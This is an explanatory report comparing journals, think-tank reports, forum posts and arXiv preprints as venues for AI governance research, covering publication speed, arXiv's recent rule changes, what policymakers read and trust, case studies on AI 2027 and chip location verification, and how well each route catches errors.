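# Where to publish AI governance research: journals, think-tank reports or forum posts

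## How does each route work, and how long does it take?

AI governance research is the study of the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. Its authors include lawyers, political scientists, economists and computer scientists in universities, think tanks, AI companies and governments. Academics often send their papers to journals, where an editor picks independent specialists to assess each paper before accepting it (peer review). Analysts at think tanks, which are policy research organisations, usually write reports that the organisation checks and publishes under its own name. Others post on public discussion sites, chiefly the effective altruism movement's EA Forum and the overlapping rationalist community's LessWrong. Researchers can also publish a preprint, which is a paper they put online before peer review, or without it, often on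 a free server called arXiv.

The choice is mostly between speed and standing. A forum post can be online within the hour. Journals are slow, but people who want AI governance to become a respected academic field argue that journal articles attract new researchers, expose ideas to criticism and make the work look legitimate to outsiders. Some people who usually prefer speed still favour journals for doctoral students, because their chapters are already in academic form and need little extra work before submission.

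Suppose a researcher finishes a paper on 1 January. It argues that governments should make AI developers report serious incidents to a regulator within three days. It draws on precedents from aviation and medicine and contains no new data.

### Journals and conferences

The author first has to pick a journal. Prestigious options in political science and international relations include *International Organization*, *International Security*, the *American Journal of Political Science* and the general science journal *PNAS*. *Global Policy*, *AI & Society*, *Nature Machine Intelligence* and the *Journal of AI Research* are less prestigious in those disciplines, but their editors are more likely to want a paper on AI governance. Depending on the angle, *Contemporary Security Policy*, *Minds and Machines* or *Law, Innovation and Technology* might also fit. The author can choose by looking up where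 similar articles appeared, then mention those articles in the letter to the editor. Editors who are normally wary of the subject can also be more open to it for a special issue on technology.

A journal's editor reads the paper and either rejects it immediately or sends it to specialists, usually two or three and usually anonymous, who recommend rejection, revision or acceptance. Most papers that aren't rejected go through at least one round of revision, then copy-editing, before they are published. Until then, other people can't read or cite the paper unless the author posts a preprint. Most journals won't consider a paper that is under review elsewhere, so if one rejects it after four months, the author has to start again at another journal. At American law journals, however, student editors choose the articles, and authors submit to many journals at once.

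Suh, Bang and Han (2025) say in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* that peer review delays publication by six months to two years. They take that range from Björk and Solomon's 2013 study of scholarly journals in general, so it is only a rough guide to AI governance today. By that estimate, the incident-reporting paper would come out between July and the January after next, or later if the first journal rejects it.

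Conferences are quicker. In computer science they review full papers, and acceptance counts as publication. The main ones for governance work are AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency), and the big machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, host relevant workshops. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time at the frontier of AI. His estimate comes from technical safety research and leaves out the wait for a deadline. Most of these conferences have one main deadline a year, so our author might publish in April or, having just missed a deadline, have to wait until next winter.

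### Think-tank reports

At a think tank, managers and colleagues do the work of a journal's editor and reviewers. Typically a research lead agrees the topic, colleagues comment on drafts, an editor tightens the text and someone senior approves its release. Any of them can delay a report, even for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a conflict with the organisation's other positions.

For some reports, the author or the organisation also recruits outside experts as reviewers. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) reviewed Luca Righetti's report on AI and bioterrorism, one of those in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Their median estimates were close to Righetti's, though every forecast was highly uncertain. This kind of review can be more thorough than that of many journals. But the organisation decides whether to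 have one, and it can publish despite the reviewers' objections, which a journal author can't do.

The organisation chooses when to publish the report, perhaps just before a summit or a vote, and anyone can cite it from then on. Each organisation sets its own timetable, so there is no general figure for the delay to compare with the one for journals. GovAI gives the fellows on its seasonal programme three months for a supervised research project, which suggests the scale of the work. For a paper that is already written, a few weeks to a few months seems a fair guess.

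Researchers at AI companies also face internal review, whichever route they choose. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there closely reviewed papers and blog posts, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

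### Forum posts

The author pastes the text into the EA Forum or LessWrong and publishes it. No editor has to approve it, though moderators can intervene. The incident-reporting paper is public on 1 January, and the first comments may arrive the same day from whoever is interested. Readers also vote on the post, and the resulting score, called karma, affects how many people see it. Anyone can link to the post or cite it immediately.

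The AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, is more selective. Would-be members have to earn the trust of existing ones, mainly by posting good work on LessWrong first, and a job in AI alignment is not enough by itself.

People also publish on forums for reasons other than speed. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual machine-learning venues. According to Transformer, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Only the last reason has much to do with time, so a faster journal wouldn't address the first two. Krueger was writing about technical safety work, but a policy analyst who has never written for a journal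 has much the same problem of not knowing how.

### Preprints

A preprint looks like a journal article and appears almost as fast as a forum post. The author uploads the paper to arXiv, where volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the field check that it is scholarly, of interest to the discipline and in the right category. They can decline it but don't give feedback, and arXiv states that moderation is not peer review. Once posted, the paper has a permanent address and anyone can cite it. Most journals will still consider it, so an author can get the early date and still submit the paper for peer review.

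Preprints can take longer to appear than they used to. The blogger fi-le (2026) expected a paper to go up the day after submission, as earlier ones had, but it was still "on hold" several days later. A preprint is still much faster than a conference. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told the publication Transformer that by the time a machine-learning conference opens, people have usually seen its big papers on Twitter.

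Authors of journal articles certainly read preprints. Suh and colleagues searched Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, for items from 2015 to 2024 with the keywords "AI" and "policy", and counted how many had at least one arXiv paper in their references. These are their American figures for selected years:

| Year | Publications found | Citing arXiv | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
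| 2015 | 108 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 2017 | 223 | 18 | 8.1% |
| 2018 | 338 | 106 | 31.4% |
| 2021 | 911 | 397 | 43.6% |
| 2023 | 1,082 | 545 | 50.4% |
| 2024 | 1,535 | 580 | 37.8% |

In Europe the share went from 4.8% in 2015 to 40.9% in 2023 and 38.4% in 2024. (The paper's text gives 48.1% for Europe in 2024 at one point, but the counts in its table, 633 out of 1,647, support the lower number.) In the US, more publications cited arXiv in 2024 than in 2023, but the share fell because the total number of publications grew much faster. This may be because AI had begun to attract authors from disciplines where preprints are rare.

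Suh and colleagues link the rise to the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT. But their table shows that the biggest American jump, from 8% to 31%, came in 2018, before either event, so these are unlikely to be the main causes.

The search term may explain part of it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule the system uses to choose its next action. Papers on this topic often cite arXiv but aren't about government, and the keyword, country and reference-list filters that Suh and colleagues describe would not remove them. It is unclear how many were included, but enough of them could inflate both the level and the trend.

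The study also counts an article on AI law in full even if the only preprint it cites is a technical one about a language model. So the study is decent evidence that people who write about AI in journals use preprints as sources, but weak evidence of how often governance researchers post preprints of their own work.

### What arXiv no longer takes

Since 31 October 2025 the preprint route has been partly closed to this field. In a notice titled *Attention Authors*, arXiv announced that review articles and position papers in its computer science category must pass peer review at a journal or conference before it will consider them. A review article surveys existing work, while a position paper argues for a view or a policy without reporting new results. The paper on incident reporting is a position paper, so its author can no longer post it on arXiv in January and send it to a journal the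 same week. A journal or conference must accept it first, so the preprint saves only the time between acceptance and publication.

arXiv presented this as firmer enforcement of old rules, 404 Media reported. Moderators had never been obliged to take such papers, but had let some in when the topic was of academic interest and they knew the researcher. Then language models made these papers easy to produce, and arXiv was getting "hundreds of review articles every month".

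In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Antoniak (2026) tested that reasoning, because arXiv had published no figures to support it. Machine-written text was more common in review papers, but there are far more ordinary research papers, and the estimated number of machine-written ones was almost six times as high. The analysis also found that the burden falls very unevenly. Computers and Society, the computer science subcategory that best fits governance papers, could lose half its papers.

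arXiv's peer-review rule should not affect a governance paper with a survey, a forecast or a new dataset. A paper that proposes a regulator or weighs policy options probably needs peer review first. Moderators have to judge the cases in between, which include a lot of legal and conceptual work that argues for a conclusion but that its authors would still call research. The rule covers only computer science, so a paper that truly belongs under economics or statistics is exempt for now, though arXiv has said that other categories may follow.

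Authors can post their papers elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford's computer scientists to deposit the papers that arXiv now refuses, and it gives each one a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes it easy to cite. Lawyers and social scientists have long used another server, SSRN. Neither puts a paper in front of the people who scan arXiv's daily listings.

The rule was still in force in July 2026, and arXiv has added others since it came in:

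- From 21 January 2026 an email address at a university or research institute no longer qualifies a newcomer to post. First-time authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported, and the aim is to stem fraudulent submissions. The endorser only has to check that the paper suits the subject area, and doesn't vouch for its correctness.
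- In May 2026 404 Media reported a one-year ban for authors who leave clear proof that they never checked a language model's output, such as invented references.
- From 1 October 2026 each author may submit two new papers a month, with at most three active at a time.

arXiv introduced the monthly cap as a stopgap. Submissions had doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. It hasn't reversed the trend so far: Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) counted 42,000 new papers in October. Few governance researchers write more than two papers a month, so the cap will rarely trouble them. The endorsement rule is the bigger obstacle, particularly for a lawyer or former official who has never posted on arXiv and doesn't know anyone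 who has.

### GovAI's publications in 2025

In practice organisations mix these routes. GovAI, one of the best-known research groups in the field, lists 28 publications, reports and working papers in its annual report for 2025. Of these, 22 link to GovAI's own website, five to arXiv, and one, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, to that report's own site. The list gives no journal or conference for any of them. Some may well have passed peer review, since a page on GovAI's site can carry a paper that also appeared elsewhere.

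The 2025 rule could affect some arXiv papers but not others. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which was posted in April, reports data, so the rule wouldn't affect it today. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report* synthesizes existing evidence and was posted in October, within weeks of the announcement. If it had been submitted a month later, moderators might have asked for proof of peer review.

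GovAI also lists eight shorter pieces, several of which are second versions of work in the main list. Peter Wills published *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* as a paper and *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* as a short analysis. Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and Stephen Clare did the same with a paper on sharing the benefits of AI between countries. Manning also wrote for *Noema* magazine, *The Republic Journal* and another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation.

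Some of the delay has causes other than the publication route. For example, one paper on the 2025 list reports US local officials' views on AI from surveys conducted in 2022 and 2023.

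## Which route reaches policymakers, and which do they believe?

Officials may read a paper without believing it, or believe it without changing policy. *How Research Affects Policy*, an economics paper about political leaders, makes a similar distinction between whether leaders value research, whether it changes their beliefs, and whether they then change policy. The distinction matters here because officials read think-tank reports more than journal articles but trust academic work more. There is too little evidence to rank the routes by how often officials act on what they read. Nearly all the data come from other fields, such as foreign policy, minimum wages and housing. For AI governance itself, the evidence in this report is a handful of case histories.

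### What officials read

TRIP (2018), a research project on international relations at the College of William & Mary, surveyed 625 people who had worked on trade, national security or development in the US executive branch under Presidents Clinton, Bush or Obama. It asked how important various sources of information were in their government jobs. These are the main answers:

| Source | Very important | Somewhat important |
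|---|---|---|
| Classified reports | 69.5% | 22.3% |
| Newspapers and magazines | 62.9% | 29.5% |
| Think-tank reports | 42.4% | 52.8% |
| Policy journal articles | 35.5% | 54.1% |
| Scholarly journal articles | 18.9% | 45.9% |
| Blogs | 11.3% | 43.0% |
| Social media | 2.1% | 21.5% |

Think-tank reports have a clear lead over scholarly articles, which have a smaller lead over blogs (65% to 54% if you add the two columns). Policy journals, presumably outlets like *Foreign Affairs*, are close to think tanks, so an academic who wants officials to read their work might do well to write a short version for one of those journals.

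TRIP respondents most often named lack of time to follow academic work as a very significant obstacle to their colleagues' use of it (56.1%), ahead of abstractness (45.4%) and poor timing (34.5%). Faster publication would help only with poor timing. A preprint of a 40-page article comes out sooner than the journal version but takes just as long to read.

The survey answers are recollections, and some are old. More than half of the respondents who gave their age were 60 or over, and the survey closed in January 2018. About a third of those who answered a separate question read blogs or other new media by international relations scholars at least a few times a week, but this figure is particularly hard to apply to forums because a known professor's blog differs from a stranger's post on LessWrong.

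### Whom they believe

The best evidence on trust comes from Canada. In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, Doberstein (2017) asked policy analysts in British Columbia's government to rate excerpts from real research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets couples share income to reduce their tax. The four-point scale ran from "not credible at all" to "very credible". Doberstein randomly switched the stated authors for half of the analysts but kept the text the same, so any difference in ratings between the two groups came from the stated authorship.

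In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein described two cases showing that a study's named source could greatly change how analysts rated it. A minimum-wage study by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, got the lowest average rating in its group under its real name. When analysts believed that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%. When a study by Toronto economists was attributed to the left-leaning Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, its odds of a higher rating fell by 68%.

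The effects look a little larger in odds than in probabilities, but they are still big for a change of name. If an analyst had a 50% chance of rating a text above some point on the scale, the first switch would raise that chance to almost 80% and the second would cut it to about 24%.

Doberstein then repeated the experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland (UBC Okanagan News, *Do think-tanks matter?*, 2016). A conference version, *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016), covers 701 analysts across all four provinces. The published replication, *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), confirmed that analysts find academic work more credible whatever its content, and that they have much less trust in sources they see as ideological. The same researcher ran both experiments, so the replication was not independent.

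That last finding may matter more for AI governance than the headline result does. The Fraser Institute and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives have well-known politics, and people expect them to disagree about minimum wages. Doberstein made an exception for the few think tanks with no obvious slant, and a technical report from one of those might lose much less credibility. The experiments also varied the author's institution, not the place of publication, so a professor who posts on a forum may keep some of the academic bonus, though no participant rated a forum post or a preprint.

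In a small experiment within its survey, TRIP asked each respondent to consider a policy that some share of international relations experts had concluded would benefit the United States, and varied the share at random. When the share was 52%, 27% of respondents said this would make them more likely to support the policy. That rose to 56% of respondents when the share was 74%, and to 77% when it was 93%. The policy was unnamed and the reaction hypothetical, but officials do seem to care whether experts agree, and a single article can't show that experts agree, wherever it is published.

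### How journal work gets in through a report

Officials may seem to prefer reading think tanks but trusting academics because the findings come from different officials, in different countries, answering different questions. But the same office could also do both, if it gets academic research through think-tank reports. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026), a working paper, analysed about 2 million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021. Among the policy documents that government bodies cite, those that cite no scientific publications most often come from other government bodies, while those that cite at least one most often come from think tanks. This pattern is especially strong in Congress.

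So a journal article can reach a committee whose staff never open the journal, if a think-tank analyst cites it in a report and the committee cites the report. This is an inference from who cites whom, since Kim and colleagues didn't trace particular findings from article to report to committee. They also define using science broadly, since one citation is enough and their database of scientific publications includes conference papers and preprints. Their comparison is among policy documents only, so it leaves out the articles that government bodies cite directly. It doesn't show that a report will carry more weight than the article would have on its own.

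Kim and colleagues found that congressional committees cite left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. The swing is sharper in the House, where Democratic majorities also cite right-leaning think tanks less. An author who publishes with a partisan think tank therefore risks being cited less if the other party wins the next election. When think tanks cite science, they also cite each other in a somewhat less partisan way, mainly because both sides draw more on non-ideological organisations such as RAND. This is only a correlation, and may arise because less divisive topics attract more science.

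Studies like this count policy citations, which are references to research in documents by governments, think tanks or international bodies. Kim and colleagues took theirs from Overton, the largest index of such documents. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 17.5 million Overton documents and found scholarly references in only 7.7%. Coverage varied a lot by country, language, topic and type of source. It is therefore normal for even useful research to have no policy citations.

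Forum posts do worst in counts of policy citations because of how Overton finds references. It matches scholarly references to DOIs, and policy references to documents it already holds. A forum post normally has no DOI and isn't in the index, so Overton would probably miss a ministry's citation of one. Overton also counts think-tank reports as policy documents, so a "policy citation" may be one think tank citing another. Staffers may also read memos before a vote that are never made public, and these counts would miss them.

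### What moves a recommendation

An official who trusts a study still has to decide whether to recommend a programme. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment on what influences that decision, with 1,713 American local officials. Each official compared pairs of invented programmes in housing, criminal justice or employee wellbeing, and said which, if either, they would recommend. Tables described the programmes by 15 features, such as cost, sample size and evaluation method, which the researchers varied at random.

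Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable rather than unfavourable politics raised the likelihood of a recommendation by 8.9 points, and being able to use existing processes raised it by 5.4. A randomised experiment, the strongest method included, raised it by only 2.2 points over a focus group, and that difference was not statistically significant. Having 5,000 participants rather than 20 raised it by 3.2. Officials also rated programmes with large effects as better studied, even though the studies were otherwise the same.

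Fewer than one in a hundred of the invited officials took part, and housing programmes are very different from frontier AI. Spohn and colleagues also didn't vary the author or the publication venue. But if their result and Doberstein's both applied to AI policy, peer review would raise an author's credibility with officials mostly through the academic label, because few officials would give research more credit for better methods.

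Spohn and colleagues also looked at nearly 16,000 research documents and found that they rarely reported political context, replication or cost. The incident-reporting paper could include what the scheme would cost, which existing agency could run it and who is likely to object, and any of the routes would have room for these details.

### Three AI cases

*AI 2027* is the clearest case of self-published work reaching senior policymakers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published this scenario about superintelligent AI on their own website in April 2025. Rodriguez and Cox report on the EA Forum that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. Press coverage helped, including Douthat's (2025) interview with Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* that May, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Vance later told Douthat that he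 had read the paper but hadn't listened to that interview.

It is harder to tell what Vance believed. Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some forum readers took this as proof that he had mostly learned from the scenario to worry about a race with China. Others thought it remarkable that he hadn't dismissed a pause outright. His answer doesn't link *AI 2027* to any decision. *AI 2027* was a forecast, so it gave him no obvious proposal to adopt. Kokotajlo's team has since published one, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which centres on a verified deal between the US and China.

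The think-tank case has a longer paper trail. It concerns checks on where AI chips are, meant to stop smuggling to China. A server at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared several methods and judged this kind the most promising. The main events were:

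- **January 2024:** The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, publishes a report with IAPS on using chips' security features for governance, as CNAS (2024) announced.
- **December 2024:** CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) lists country-level location checks among the measures that chipmakers could implement immediately.
- **May 2025:** Senator Tom Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law.
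- **July 2025:** The White House's AI Action Plan calls for exploring location verification, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported.
- **March 2026:** The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves an amended bill 42–0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* page.
- **November 2026:** The bill is one of three on chip security that could go into the Senate's annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

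The order of events is consistent with think tanks having supplied the idea, and that seems likely to be at least part of the explanation, but the documents don't establish it. The announcement from Cotton's office, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025), names no think tank, and CNAS's December paper noted that lawmakers were already interested in security features for chips. The paper mostly recommended research funding and incentives for chipmakers, and it warned against rushing. The bill's six-month mandate relies on the same mechanism but is a different policy.

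Other groups backed the bill once it existed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, endorsed it, and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argued for it from the right. Their support came too late to explain the bill's origin, but it may help explain how far the bill got.

Research was also useful when the chip industry attacked the plan as impractical. Transformer reported that IAPS had estimated the checks would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Conversation mattered too, since Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do what the plan required while their trade association was calling the requirements potentially infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry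 Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing, so citation counts would have missed it.

The influence of journal articles on policymakers is harder to trace. In May 2024 *Science* published a paper on managing extreme AI risks by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which had been online as a preprint since the previous October. Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which was written for governments, so a citation of the paper there would be weak evidence that publication in *Science* made a difference.

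### Who pays for the report

Doberstein's experiments changed the name of the institution but not its funder, so they can't show how funding affects credibility. They do make it plausible that funding can reduce credibility, because readers use donors as one cue to an organisation's politics. In the chip debate, ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* backed the Act. GeoComply sells location technology, which gives officials an easy reason to discount the paper's facts, even if they are right.

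Donors are a less obvious problem than customers, and AI safety groups rely heavily on a few of them. When two think tanks agree, one official may see independent confirmation, while another may suspect that both are repeating the view of a shared funder. Disclosing funding at least lets readers judge for themselves. When Transformer quoted an expert from the Future of Life Institute on chip tracking, it noted that the institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.

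Some AI safety organisations prefer to pass as ordinary security or technology think tanks. Their critics say that if this works, officials have no particular reason to call them about AI, and if it doesn't, officials conclude that they are hiding something. I expect being found out would hurt an organisation more than being open about its focus, but the Canadian results are a reason it might take the risk.

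### Should researchers become advocates?

Some advocates think the choice of venue is mostly a distraction, because academic work reaches the law only in diluted form. A typical paper compares types of policy in general terms. It might help a specialist criticise a particular proposal, which might help someone draft a bill, which might help someone else promote it to congressional offices, with something lost at each step. Such research is only as useful as the frontline work it supports, so when few people are talking to legislators, another researcher adds little.

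These advocates estimate that the US has at least three AI governance researchers for every advocate. They want as many researchers as possible to switch to advocacy, and the rest to study questions that matter to pending bills. They suggest that researchers who believe they influence policy ask themselves which officials they spoke to this month and what those officials then did differently.

The best reply is that advocates need research to answer the questions that follow their pitch. Congressional staff ask why existing laws aren't enough, or why developers can't just program in the right goals, and a good lobbyist without a research background may have no answer. Nobody could have lobbied for location checks on chips before someone had worked out how to do them. The advocates' test also would not count research that serves as background. Among TRIP respondents who drew on social science,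 68.1% said it mainly gave them the intellectual background for their work, and only 23.6% said it applied directly to specific parts.

This reply is more convincing for the chip papers than for a general survey of policy options that nobody uses. The ratio of researchers to advocates means little unless we also know whether advocates already have more usable proposals than they can present. But the advocates are right that publication is a weak way to reach a particular official. The incident-reporting paper's author can act on that without changing careers. A two-page summary and a few meetings with the staff who would write the rule would probably gain the paper more readers than a different venue would.

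## How well does each route catch mistakes?

The extra credibility that officials give academic authors doesn't show that journals catch more mistakes than think tanks or forums do. Nobody seems to have put the same AI governance papers through each kind of check and counted the remaining errors. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, research grants and experimental social science, where a mistake is usually a flawed method or a result that doesn't hold up. Governance papers tend to go wrong in other ways. The incident-reporting paper, for example, might misread an aviation rule or repeat a proposal that a legal scholar made ten years ago.

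The routes differ in who does the checking and how much power the checkers have:

| Route | Who picks the reviewers | Can they stop publication? | Can readers see the criticism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | An editor | They advise and the editor decides | Usually not |
| Think tank | The organisation or the author | Managers can, outside experts usually can't | Only if the organisation publishes it |
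| Forum | Nobody, since readers volunteer | No | Yes, in the comments |

Guest editors at Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance screen each paper and send it to at least two reviewers, according to the journal's *Review process*. At least one reviewer must come from outside the editorial board, and authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names (double-blind review).

GovAI also puts its reports through double-blind review, but in a field this small, reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) thanks two of these reviewers by name and lists one of them among the people whose discussions and interviews helped the report, though that doesn't mean the review was lax.

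### What referees find

The most direct test of referees is to plant errors and see how many they report. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) did this with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each reviewer got three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. On average, reviewers found 2.6 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Short training courses made little difference. The reviewers most often caught a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject the paper noticed it.

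Journals use more than one referee, which helps. If each referee had a 29% chance of spotting any given error, independently of the others, two would find about half of the errors and three about 64%. The real figures are probably lower, because some errors are easier to spot than others and referees will tend to spot the same ones.

Another test is whether work that reviewers rate highly does well later. Two economists found that, among more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a score one standard deviation worse went with about 15% fewer citations, even after they allowed for the applicant's record. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse.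 Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being chosen, compared with 50% in a lottery.

These results are compatible because reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but are poor at ranking the strong ones. A journal that has to reject most of its good submissions probably has the same trouble choosing among them. Journal referees do have an easier job than grant reviewers, because they can read the finished work. At four leading economics journals, papers that referees recommended more strongly later got more citations.

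But citations measure attention, which false results can also attract. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, looked at 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science whose experiments other teams had repeated. The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded. After the failures became public, only 12% of new citations to those papers mentioned the failure.

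Experts who bet on the outcomes beforehand predicted fairly well which papers would fail, so specialists could see the weaknesses. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers apply lower standards to more interesting results, though they can't test this with their data. If they are right, reviewers may be too lenient on alarming results in AI governance, because those are often the interesting ones.

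Newer evidence covers far more journals. Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026) describes a programme called SCORE, in which 865 researchers examined nearly 3,900 social and behavioural science articles from 62 journals. One of the resulting papers, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), judged success in 13 ways. The replication rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the method, with a median of 49%. The typical effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some of that shrinkage is normal when researchers repeat only positive results, and a failed replication doesn't prove that the original team made a mistake.

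Nobody has run this test on forum posts or think-tank reports, so it doesn't show that journals are no better than forums. Most governance papers also have no experiment to repeat. A good referee for the incident-reporting paper would probably know the earlier literature and could check whether the aviation precedent supports the argument, but no referee could say whether a three-day deadline would work.

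Error counts also leave out referees' effect on drafts. In a 2008 survey, 89% of researchers said peer review had improved the presentation of their last paper or corrected errors in it. They may overstate the benefit because they depend on the system, but authors are well placed to notice when a referee's report made them fix something.

### Votes and comments

Forums use karma for some of the sorting that editors do elsewhere. Like citations, karma is a reasonable guide to what the community finds interesting but a poor guide to what is true. Critics point out that most voters aren't experts on the topic and tend to reward visible effort and conclusions they already hold. Votes also come early, so if someone finds a serious mistake on the third day, most of the people who read and upvoted the post on the first day will never know.

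Comments are more useful than votes. One researcher's AI paper was peer reviewed and also discussed online. The researcher said the criticism that has held up best, that growth was faster than exponential, came only from LessWrong and Twitter, not from the referees.

A May 2026 EA Forum post, *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*, shows how quickly a forum can correct a mistake. The post recommended a paid review service that the author believed belonged to the academic publisher Wiley. A commenter, Clara Torres Latorre, pointed out that it didn't, and the author corrected the post and credited her. A journal might have taken months to print a correction. But anyone could have found this mistake by checking the company's website. Finding a misread statute takes a lawyer, and a forum can't guarantee that one will read the post.

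Some defenders of forums think the author matters more than the venue. They would trust a post by a writer with a strong record over the median peer-reviewed paper, though they concede that the median paper is better than the typical forum post. That seems right, but it's little help to readers who don't know the writers, or to writers who don't yet have a record.

Technical AI safety researchers have argued at length on LessWrong about whether they should submit more work to conferences. Supporters say referees would quickly see that some forum research repeats older work or is half thought out, and that writing for strangers forces authors to think more clearly. Opponents say preparing conference papers could halve some people's research output, and that there are quicker ways to reach specialists. One opponent, who works partly on neuroscience, emails neuroscientists for comments on drafts.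 This person also reads the neuroscientists' papers closely, and some of them have said that nobody else may have done so except collaborators and referees.

The worry about repeating old work also applies to governance, probably more strongly. Lawyers and public administration scholars have studied regulators for decades, and someone who mainly reads AI forums could easily miss all of that work. Emailing specialists works just as well for a policy paper. The complaint about lost research time is less convincing here, because much of a governance project is reading and writing anyway, and a journal version takes less time away from experiments.

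### Paying for expert review

*EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* proposes a middle option, commissioned review, in which an organisation itself hires outside specialists to review its work. It suggests having them review the research proposal as well as the draft, since an avoidable error is much easier to fix before the work starts. The author also thinks better research would persuade more people outside effective altruism.

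The post's main example is METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. The author says that METR guessed the human times for most of its longer tasks instead of measuring them, and that outside reviewers could have made it disclose its limitations better. Another commenter noted that the author hadn't put these objections through peer review either, and thought it unfair to suggest that METR was misleading people on purpose. Even if the complaint is accurate, a review might not have changed METR's results, because timing people on very long tasks is expensive and reviewers don't pay for the measurements they ask for.

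Several replies were about cost and time. A mathematician said their last review had taken 10 to 15 hours, which they valued at $300 to $500, and another commenter thought the market price would be higher. The mathematician also didn't believe anyone could reliably find a suitable reviewer and get a report within ten days. Referees in their field usually get 60 to 90 days. Someone else said some effective altruist organisations had tried conventional peer review and been disappointed, partly because relevant experts were hard to find.

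An organization that commissions reviews of its own work can ignore the criticism. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned academic reviews of some of its better-known reports. According to one commenter, not all of the reviews were enthusiastic, and the funder didn't always act on them. Critics of commissioned review say that authors learn who reviewed their work, which gives reviewers who want to be hired again a reason to be lenient.

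Publishing the reviews would at least let readers see when an organisation has ignored one, but it also exposes the reviewers. The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes expert evaluations of research, lists the arguments for and against signing reviews in *Policies/issues discussion*. Signing gives reviewers a reputation to protect and discourages unfair attacks, while anonymity protects them from powerful authors and makes it easier to be honest about friends' work. The Unjournal has let evaluators choose whether to sign.

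### The review of the bioterrorism report

Righetti's report describes its outside review in unusual detail, which makes it a good case to examine closely. It estimates how much future AI systems could raise the risk that an individual or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. Its model multiplies estimates of how many people would be able to carry out an attack, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die.

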